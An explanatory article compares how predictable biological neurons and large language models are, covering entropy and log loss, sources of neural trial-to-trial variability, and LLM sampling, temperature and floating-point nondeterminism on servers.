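# Predictability of Neural Network Behaviour Compared with Biological Neural Systems

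## What does it mean to predict a brain or a neural network?

A brain and a large artificial neural network both turn inputs into outputs, and in both, the same input can lead to different outputs. A person asked the same question twice may answer in different words, and so may a chatbot. One can therefore describe either as a probabilistic system by stating the probability of each possible output given the input and the system's internal state.

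Predictability is how well an observer can anticipate a system's outputs. It depends on the system, but also on what the observer wants to anticipate, what she can measure, and how much computation she can use. Two people can disagree about whether a system is predictable simply because they want to predict different things, so it helps to define terms before looking at results.

### Neurons, units and tokens

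Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion of them, though Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number is uncertain and puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion. Neurons receive most of their signals at synapses, junctions where a neighbouring cell releases chemical messengers across a narrow gap. Excitatory inputs make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory inputs make it less likely. In the textbook account, these inputs add up as they travel along the cell's branches, called dendrites, and if the voltage at the base of the outgoing fibre crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that triggers the release of messengers at its own synapses.

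*A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, an article on how dendrites combine signals, treats this scheme as a drastic simplification of neurons, which arguably have the most complex shapes of any cells. Even so, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of such threshold devices can carry out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, and artificial neural networks descend from their model.

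An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts. Each unit in it multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\phi$:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is one more adjustable number, and the result $a$ is the unit's activation. A weight corresponds loosely to the strength of a synapse. An activation corresponds even more loosely to a neuron's firing rate, since a spike is an event at a particular moment and an activation is a number.

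A large language model (LLM) is a large artificial neural network that produces text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of a text that the model should continue with "Berlin": this token should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To arrive at such numbers, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in a vocabulary of some tens of thousands, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

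$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The weights and the text so far completely determine the scores, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The random step comes afterwards, when a separate procedure draws one token according to the probabilities, often after reshaping them with a setting known as temperature. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again.

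### Three things one might predict

Both systems fit the same expression:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{internal state})$$

The vertical bar means "given". For a brain, the input might be a picture, and the output might be the spikes of one neuron or a spoken answer. The internal state includes the voltages of the cells, the strengths of the synapses and any activity already under way when the picture appeared. Experimenters observe only a small part of this state. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the internal state consists of the weights and the activations. Since the activations follow from the weights and the text, anyone who has the weights can in principle reconstruct the whole state, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain.

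There are at least three different things an observer could try to predict with this expression.

| Target | Example for a brain | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| One exact output | The timing of a neuron's next ten spikes | The exact wording of the next reply |
| The distribution of outputs | How often a picture evokes no spike, one spike, two spikes and so on | The probability of every possible next token |
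| A property of behaviour | Whether a person answers a question correctly | Whether the model refuses a request |

Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme for anticipating how AI systems perform, describes a customer who asks a language model for a marketing speech. The customer wants original, even surprising, wording but would like to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. These wishes are compatible because the probability of a property is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that have it. For example, a model can be nearly certain to refuse a request even if each of a thousand possible wordings of the refusal is very unlikely.

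### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens and samples one of them accordingly. An observer who knows these probabilities but nothing else about the draw can be right at best 70% of the time, by always guessing the most likely token.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty the distribution $P$ leaves:

$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

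For the three tokens this comes to $0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.2 \times 2.322 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 1.16$ bits. The next token is therefore slightly more uncertain than a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of one bit, even though one candidate is much more likely than the others. If the probabilities stayed the same for twenty tokens in a row, the single most likely continuation would appear with probability $0.7^{20}$, or less than once in a thousand runs. An observer who knew the distribution exactly would almost never predict the whole text.

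Log loss is a penalty for probabilistic predictions. If a predictor assigned probability $Q(y)$ to the outcome $y$ that then occurred, the penalty is $-\log_2 Q(y)$, which is small for an outcome that the predictor considered likely and very large for one it had all but ruled out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the predictor's distribution $Q$ lies from the true distribution $P$:

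$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The three quantities fit together in one line:

$$\text{average log loss} = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

A second observer also bets on the leading token, but assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Counting correct guesses would not distinguish her from the first observer, because she is right exactly as often. Her average log loss, however, is 2.01 bits, of which 1.16 is the entropy and about 0.86 comes from her overconfidence (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). A third observer who gives each token a probability of one third does better than she does, with a loss of 1.58 bits.

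Developers train language models by reducing log loss on large collections of text. Because nobody knows the true distribution $P$ of human text, they cannot tell from the measured loss alone how much of it is entropy and how much a better model could remove.

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability $q$ occur a fraction $q$ of the time. The overconfident observer is not calibrated, because she states 98% and is right 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless, for example by giving the long-run frequency of rain every morning. A language model's probabilities concern which token comes next, as Aboulalaâ stresses, so a model can be perfectly calibrated about tokens while assigning a high probability to a false statement that people often write. He adds that later training on human feedback tends to make the token probabilities themselves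 overconfident.

Neuroscientists often predict quantities such as a firing rate, where the usual score is explained variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The $y_i$ are the measured values, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions and $\bar{y}$ the average measurement. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* modelled activity in the visual cortex from the stimulus, the animal's behaviour and the internal state of the brain. The model accounted for 27% of the variability of single neurons and 53% of the variance in the averaged activity of the population. The average is probably easier to predict in part because fluctuations that neurons do not share cancel out. The 27% is also closer to the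 best achievable score than it looks, because responses that vary between identical trials impose a noise ceiling below 100%.

### Irreducible uncertainty and ignorance

The two parts of log loss, entropy and divergence, correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy is irreducible, or "aleatoric", uncertainty, which remains even for a predictor that has the true output probabilities, given what it is allowed to observe. Divergence reflects "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which a better-informed predictor would not have. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve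 only the uncertainty about the word.

A single probability may not show whether an observer is uncertain because the outcome is random or because they lack information. An observer who is certain that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. So does an observer who does not know how the coin is weighted and considers every bias equally likely. Only the second observer would learn anything about the coin's bias by watching a hundred tosses.

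The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on what the observer can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured, so even the ideal classifier has to guess in the region of overlap. Measuring a second feature separates the classes and removes this seemingly irreducible uncertainty. But a model with more features needs more data, so uncertainty from ignorance may grow as irreducible uncertainty shrinks. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the roll of a die is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic information, and random only relative to a coarser description that omits it.

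Experimenters leave much of what affects a brain's activity unmeasured, so *Neural variability, or lack thereof* recommends the term "unexplained variability" over "noise". For example, neurons in the visual cortex can take part in mental imagery, so an experimenter who records them in the dark without knowing that the subject is imagining a scene will see large variability with no apparent cause. Extra measurements do not always help, though. In mice, spontaneous movements account for a substantial part of the activity in visual cortex, but *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* found that in macaque monkeys they account for very little once experimenters control for the image on the retina.

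### Why a deterministic system can still be unpredictable

Even if enough information would make a die roll certain, a deterministic system can be unpredictable in practice. An observer may not know the system's full state. She may have measured it with a tiny error that grows until the forecast is worthless, as happens in chaotic systems. Or she may know the rules exactly but lack the computing power to use them.

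*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of information around this last possibility. Its clearest example is the pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the string. If the generator is as strong as cryptographers conjecture some to be, no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can guess the next digit noticeably better than chance without the seed. Software commonly uses pseudorandom generators, though not always cryptographically strong ones, to draw a language model's tokens. A user may therefore be unable to reduce their uncertainty about a draw, even though an operator who controls the seed and the rest of the computation can determine it exactly.

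The operator can predict the model by running an exact copy of it. This is a real advantage over the neuroscientist, but a limited one. A copy costs as much to run as the original, and its output covers only the inputs that someone has tried. The more useful question is often whether a method much cheaper than the system can do the job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition of unpredictability:

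$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right]$$

A system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty $S$ (log loss, say) that any predictor $\hat{p}$ in a family $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve on the property $v$ of interest within a budget $b$. The paper imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. A simple formula with one variable, how winding the road is, predicts the successes of one system quite well. For two others, even a formula that also includes fog captures hardly any pattern. This hypothetical example shows how systems with the same average performance can differ greatly in how complex a predictor they require.

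Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that no method of predicting a large neural network can be trusted if it takes less computation than running the network. He compares the network to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 entries are correct. A theory of the network would likewise be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use it would be to run the network on the exact input in question.

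The comparison with a lookup table seems too strong. A lookup table has no structure that links one entry to the next, whereas a trained network represents similar contexts by similar internal vectors, which Aboulalaâ gives as the reason it can handle text that wasn't in its training data. A predictor that needs little compute could use that regularity. But Worden is right that the regularity comes without a guarantee. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a case in which changing one word of a scathing film review, "this" to "that", changes a trained classifier's output from negative to positive. Exceptions like this one rule out a guarantee for every input, but statistical prediction over many inputs can still work.

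How much the exceptions matter depends on whether the system will meet new conditions or familiar ones, like those in which the observer collected her data. A long record of tosses gives a good estimate of a coin's bias, but not of the bias of another coin that replaces it. Collecting more data under familiar conditions may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden fact has two equally likely values, and data from familiar conditions can never reveal which value is correct. A million more observations of the same kind leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single observation from the condition missing from the data removes it. Someone who wants to know how a brain or a language model will behave in unfamiliar circumstances may therefore learn more from one well-chosen unusual test than from many more of the usual ones.

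## Why does a brain respond differently to the same input?

Neuroscientists often show an animal the same picture dozens of times and record a neuron's response each time. The differences between these responses are called trial-to-trial variability. A little of this variability comes from the input itself, which is only approximately the same each time even when carefully controlled. Photons arrive at random, so a dim flash that delivers 100 photons to the eye on average will often deliver 90 or 110. The rest of the variability arises inside the animal, at every scale from single molecules to the whole brain.

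### Ion channels and the timing of spikes

A neuron's voltage changes when ions (charged atoms) flow through ion channels, which are protein pores in the cell's membrane. Heat jostles these proteins, so each channel opens and closes partly at random. This channel noise matters little where many channels act together, because their fluctuations mostly cancel. For example, the squid's giant axon (an axon is a neuron's outgoing fibre) can be a millimetre wide and behaves almost deterministically. But the axon branches that make up most local connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.3 micrometres wide. In axons thinner than that, a single channel opening spontaneously can trigger a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, such spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless for communication, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that size.

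Channel noise also affects how fast a spike travels. In simulations of an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, sixty identical inputs produced spikes whose timing drifted apart by milliseconds as they travelled. Aldworth, Bender and Miller (2012), in *Information Transmission in Cercal Giant Interneurons Is Unaffected by Axonal Conduction Noise*, measured the effect in cricket giant interneurons and found it too small to limit how accurately the cells encode sensory signals. These cells have unusually thick axons, so the result may not apply to the thin fibres of the cortex.

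Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how much noise enters when a cortical neuron turns its input into spikes. Working with slices of living rat cortex, they used drugs to block signals from other cells and injected current directly into one neuron at a time. A constant current lasting 0.9 seconds evoked nearly the same number of spikes on every repetition, but the timing of later spikes was less consistent. The standard deviation was 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike and 31 milliseconds for the last.

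They then added rapid fluctuations to the current, to imitate the input that a neuron receives in a living brain, and replayed the same fluctuating current 20 to 25 times. The spikes lined up across repetitions from beginning to end. In the most reliable set of responses from each of ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below one millisecond. Precision declined when the experimenters made the fluctuations slower. A sharp rise in current probably carries the voltage across the threshold so quickly that noise has little time to shift the spike. So a neuron that looks unreliable under constant current can be very reliable under a more natural one. However, the experiment deliberately left out the synapses, which are a much larger source of randomness.

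### Neurotransmitter release and the Fano factor

When a spike reaches a synapse, it may release chemical messengers called neurotransmitters, which are stored in small packets called vesicles. At many synapses in the brain, each spike releases the contents of either one vesicle or none, and the probability of release is typically low.

Suppose a connection between two neurons has five independent release sites, each of which releases a vesicle with probability 0.3. The probability that all five fail is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so roughly one spike in six has no effect on the receiving cell. The number of vesicles released has a mean of $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ and a variance of $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 1.05$. Dividing one by the other gives the Fano factor, a standard measure of variability in neuroscience:

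$$F = \frac{\text{variance of the count}}{\text{mean of the count}} = \frac{1.05}{1.5} = 0.7$$

The Fano factor is 0 for a count that never changes and 1 for a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a fixed average rate. Researchers usually apply the measure to a neuron's spikes. Some cortical neurons have Fano factors close to 0, while others reach 1 or more.

Chance also affects the response to a released vesicle. A vesicle holds around 2,000 molecules, but the number varies, and so does the distance they diffuse to reach the receptors on the other side. The response typically varies by more than 20% of its average size, and in many synapses these random sources are enough to account for all of that variation. However, mechanisms adjust the release probability according to the synapse's past activity, so an observer who doesn't know this history may mistake a change in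 the probability for chance.

The same ambiguity affects the Fano factor. Suppose a neuron's spikes follow a Poisson process on every trial, but its expected count $\lambda$ differs between trials. Then

$$F = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{\text{E}[\lambda]}$$

where $\text{E}[\lambda]$ is the average of $\lambda$ over trials. If $\lambda$ is 5 when an animal is drowsy and 15 when it is alert, and each state occurs on half the trials, the mean is 10, the variance of $\lambda$ is 25, and the Fano factor is 3.5. An experimenter who kept track of alertness could analyse the two groups of trials separately and would find a Fano factor of 1 in each. The measure alone cannot tell her whether a high value comes from noise or from something she forgot to record.

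### Background input and irregular firing

A cortical neuron receives signals from thousands of synapses, which should make its firing more regular. When $N$ independent inputs add up, the signal grows in proportion to $N$ but the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. If a neuron needs 100 small, randomly timed inputs to produce a spike, and no charge leaks away in the meantime, the interval between two spikes is the sum of 100 random waits. The standard deviation of that interval is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 10%, of its mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for perfectly regular firing and 1 for a Poisson process.

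In *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, Softky and Koch (1993) compared models that sum many small independent inputs with recordings from about 250 neurons in two visual areas of awake macaque monkeys. Firing slows down after a stimulus appears, so they first sorted the intervals between spikes by firing rate to avoid counting the slowdown as irregularity. The intervals' coefficients of variation were between 0.5 and 1, close to that of a completely random process. The models predicted much more regular firing at the same rates, and so did a detailed simulation of a neuron from a cat's cortex.

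Softky and Koch's simulated neuron fired irregularly enough only when they gave its dendrites strong currents of their own, which made the cell respond to inputs that arrived within about a millisecond of each other. They also allowed that many inputs might instead arrive at the same time. Stevens and Zador (1998) tested this possibility in *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* by injecting artificial synaptic currents into neurons in brain slices. Currents that mimicked synchronous inputs reproduced the irregular firing, but those that mimicked independent inputs did not.

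Another explanation relies on inhibition. *Winnerless competition in clustered balanced networks* (Rost, Deger and Nawrot, 2017) reviews models in which the excitatory and inhibitory inputs to each neuron cancel on average, so that chance imbalances between them trigger the spikes. Such a network fires irregularly even if every unit is deterministic, because its dynamics are chaotic. All of these explanations attribute the irregularity mainly to the input that a neuron receives from the surrounding network, and an experimenter who records a single cell sees almost none of that input.

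### What happens when a stimulus arrives

A brain is already active before a stimulus appears, and its activity differs from one trial to the next. *Stimulus onset quenches neural variability* (Churchland, Yu and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a stimulus increases or reduces these differences, using 14 datasets from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats. Some animals were anaesthetised and others were performing tasks, and the stimuli ranged from moving dots to a reward of juice. In every dataset, variability fell when the stimulus arrived.

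Churchland and colleagues measured variability in most of the datasets by the Fano factor of spike counts in short windows, usually of 50 milliseconds. Stimuli tend to raise firing rates, which could by itself lower the Fano factor, because a neuron needs a brief recovery after each spike and this makes fast firing more regular. To control for this, they compared sets of responses that had the same distribution of average rates before and after the stimulus. They also looked separately at cases in which a neuron's average rate hardly changed, and the Fano factor fell there too. The firing rates of these seemingly unresponsive neurons had varied widely between trials before the stimulus and converged on a similar value after it.

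In two of the areas, recordings from arrays of 96 electrodes could separate variability shared by many neurons from variability private to each neuron. Shared variability fell by 40% and 66% in the visual cortex of two monkeys. In another monkey, it fell by 45% and 53% on two days in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Private variability changed less, which suggests that an input stabilises the state of the network as a whole.

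The finding applies to variability around a given firing rate, and total variability can still increase. In one dataset from anaesthetised monkeys, neurons in the visual cortex were nearly silent before the stimulus, so their firing rates could not vary much. The variance of those rates more than doubled once the stimulus made the neurons fire.

Some of the remaining variability shows up in behaviour. In one experiment, a monkey saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. On one trial, activity in the premotor cortex followed its usual course until the signal, then deviated from it before returning. The monkey took 629 milliseconds to react on that trial, compared with 240 to 375 on all the others. Averaging over trials would have hidden this deviation, and treating it as noise would have discarded a good predictor of the monkey's behaviour.

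### Arousal, attention and movement

Shared fluctuations have several causes that an experimenter can at least partly measure. In a review titled *Cortical Variability and Challenges for Modeling Approaches*, Balaguer-Ballester (2017) finds compelling evidence that rises and falls in the activity of whole populations of neurons produce a substantial part of the variability in individual cells. Attention often reduces the fluctuations that pairs of neurons share, but it can increase them when it varies a lot between trials, presumably because each lapse shifts many neurons at once.

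Movement also makes the brain's responses to the same input vary, and it has a larger effect in the visual cortex of mice than in that of macaques. An experimenter who films a mouse can use its movements to predict some of the neural activity that would otherwise look spontaneous.

In *Mesoscale neuronal granular trial variability in vivo illustrated by nonlinear recurrent network*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid some of these influences by bypassing the senses. They delivered identical one-second bursts of electrical pulses to the claustrum, a structure beneath the cortex, and recorded up to 40,000 cortical neurons at once in each mouse. The bursts came several minutes apart so that the animal could return to rest. Patterns of activity were more alike across trials after the stimulus than before it, in line with what Churchland and colleagues found, but individual neurons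 still responded differently every time.

Xiao and colleagues then simulated a randomly connected network with little noise, and its responses to a repeated input varied in similar ways. They conclude that variability is an unavoidable property of complex nonlinear networks. The simulation shows that a network's responses can vary substantially even when its units have little noise. But in the experiment, the mice were free to run on a treadmill, and their running and pupil size tracked their neural activity. The state of the brain therefore differed between trials even though the electrical input was identical, so the experiment does not show that the variability would remain unexplained if someone could measure that state completely.

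### Adaptation and learning

Repeating an experiment also changes the brain. A neuron's ion channels can retain a trace of earlier activity for several hundred milliseconds. Over longer periods, sensory neurons adapt to recent conditions. *Cell anatomy and network input explain differences within but not between leech touch cells at two different locations* (2023) cautions that changes across repeated stimulation may reflect this adaptation rather than noise. Learning alters the strengths of synapses, and those changes can last.

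Slow changes of this kind can inflate measures of variability. If a Poisson neuron's expected response falls steadily from 15 spikes to 5 during a session, its Fano factor will be about 1.8 over the whole session, though it is 1 at any given moment. Plotting the responses in the order they occurred would reveal the decline. To limit such effects, Xiao and colleagues avoided chronic stimulation, which can alter the connections between brain regions.

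### Noise or unmeasured state?

Researchers on both sides of the debate accept that ion channels and synapses behave randomly at the molecular scale. They disagree about how much of the variability in a living brain's responses comes from this randomness and how much comes from unmeasured variables.

Noise may explain why responses vary. Random events at synapses can account for all of the variation observed in many connections. Neurons can also amplify small disturbances, since a cell close to its threshold may fire or stay silent depending on a few ion channels. Behaviour provides some evidence too. When people judge something with two senses at once, such as sight and touch, they give more weight to the more reliable sense, and their judgements vary by about as much as they would if the errors of the two senses were independent noise. If the senses are equally reliable, for example, the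 variance is half that of either sense alone. If lapses of attention caused most of the errors, both senses would tend to err together and the benefit would be smaller. This is good evidence that the errors are independent, but deterministic fluctuations in two separate sensory pathways would produce the same result.

On the other side, Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) point out that cortical neurons fire variably in the living brain but very repeatably in slices, which makes a random spike generator an unlikely explanation. Rost and colleagues add, citing measurements in slices, that variable synapses cannot account for the large differences between trials in living animals either. They also argue that averaging over many neurons should reduce noise from the senses at each further stage of processing, yet firing becomes more variable in higher areas of the cortex. This argument counts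 against sensory noise in particular, since noise that arises afresh in every cell could still accumulate from stage to stage.

Spike statistics can't show whether the variability is random or deterministic, because deterministic networks can produce spike trains that look like a Poisson process, much as a pseudorandom generator produces digits that look random. A decisive test would return an entire brain to exactly the same state and repeat the input, which nobody can do. Both explanations can also be true at once. The editorial *Neuronal Stochastic Variability* (2016) traces variability both to random events in cells and to chaotic network dynamics, and a chaotic network could amplify a single failed release of neurotransmitter into a large difference later on.

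The evidence for unmeasured state is strongest for fluctuations that many neurons share, because these change with the stimulus and sometimes predict behaviour. Better recordings should make more of this shared variability predictable. It is less clear whether the variability private to each neuron also reflects unmeasured state. Churchland and colleagues treat it as noise in their analysis, but note that it need not originate inside the cell. Either way, an observer who cannot follow individual vesicles and channels cannot predict it in practice, so it limits any model's accuracy on single trials.

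## Why does a language model answer the same question differently?

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will often give two different answers, even though a language model with fixed weights should always compute the same scores for the same text. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random, but some is an unintended effect of how computers add numbers. Two models trained the same way can also behave differently, because training starts from random weights.

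### Temperature and sampling

To control how random the choice of token will be, the software divides every score by a number $T$, the temperature, before it applies the softmax formula:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 1.20 bits to 0.64. A higher temperature raises the entropy, but no temperature changes which token ranks first.

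A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software treats it as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. At any other temperature, the software uses a pseudorandom generator to draw each token. Reusing the generator's seed gives the same tokens if the probabilities haven't changed.

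Developers have good reasons to want randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that greedy decoding often produces repetitive text, and that sampling several solutions to a maths problem and taking the most common answer improves accuracy. Many systems limit the randomness by discarding unlikely tokens. One method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total. With a total of 0.9, it would drop the third token in the example above.

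A temperature above zero doesn't guarantee variety, however. In the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a model's suggestions for an unconventional cat name, three at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.7, were all variations on "Sir Whiskerflame". If one token scores ten points higher than the next-highest, the next-highest has less than one chance in 20,000 of being chosen at a temperature of 1.

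Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told models how many heads had come up in ten coin tosses and asked how many to expect in a hundred. They used each answer to simulate ten more tosses, then asked again. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini behaved as if it simply scaled up the observed proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers settled into the same spread wherever the sequence began, as random draws would. When the question was about life expectancy, all the models' answers looked random, including GPT-4o mini's. How much a model's answers vary therefore depends on the question as well as the temperature.

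### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding should make the answer to a given prompt completely repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they may have to round after every addition. With three significant digits, for example, the order of addition affects the total:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000$$

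$$1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010$$

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated the effect by adding eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces, and each sum can introduce similar tiny discrepancies.

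The order in which a computer adds the numbers behind one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. To use them efficiently, a server groups requests from several users into a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processors and must add four numbers for each request. For one request, the processors split the work and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. For four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add the numbers from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$.

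Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It also notes that the calculations a language model performs while answering normally contain no step that depends on which processor finishes first. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would produce exactly the same answers. But a single user can't see the other requests, so she lacks information that affects the result, like an experimenter who didn't record whether the animal was drowsy or alert.

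Most rounding differences don't affect the text, because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a run with a different hardware or batch configuration, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The rest of the answer could then diverge too, because the model was continuing a different text.

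Even with a fixed seed, a model's answers can vary at higher temperatures. Aboulalaâ compares drawing a token to throwing a dart. If the dart lands very close to the boundary between two tokens, a small shift in the probabilities can change which one it hits.

### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so a prediction of the exact text would usually fail. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A user asking where he was born would hardly notice the difference.

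Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences also affect how often a model is right. They ran four small models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. In the common 16-bit format BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, its accuracy was the same in all twelve.

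The set contains only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Average accuracy over many questions can therefore be fairly stable even when the text of almost every answer changes.

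Reasoning models seem especially prone to diverge because they write so much and often give the leading tokens nearly equal probabilities. On the competition problems, the length of answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models in BF16, compared with 119 and 211 for the other two. The length limits exaggerate this difference somewhat, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

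In other tests, the effects on benchmark scores were smaller. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, usually weights) three times at temperature 0. The standard deviation of its scores was below half a point on each of the five tasks measured. According to the paper, a score depends more on which questions are in the benchmark than on differences between runs.

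### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. After this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

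The slowdown occurs because the best way to divide the work depends on batch size, and batch invariance rules out adapting to it. Estimates of the slowdown differ. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average of 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the throughput of a whole batch of eleven requests fell by 56% when only one of them needed a repeatable answer. These slowdowns may be why operators have mostly used such modes for debugging.

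Zhao and colleagues found a faster alternative to batch-invariant calculations. They observed that most standard calculations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, if the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with the ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations and 32.6 with their method. Another option is higher precision, but according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. It also still rounds, so disagreements can still occur, though rarely.

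Joshi and colleagues argue against making repeatability the default goal. A model represents a distribution over answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time, greedy decoding may never reveal it, whereas a hundred independent samples would include at least one dangerous answer 63% of the time. This is a strong reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but a much weaker reason to tolerate accidental variation, because repeatable arithmetic doesn't require greedy decoding. SGLang, for instance, lets users attach a seed to each request, so they can sample a hundred answers with different seeds and reproduce any of them.

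### Models trained from different seeds

Training begins with random weights and presents the data in a shuffled order, and a seed usually determines both. Changing the seed produces a different model from the same training recipe. Someone who always uses one model won't see this variation, but it limits what anyone can predict from the recipe alone.

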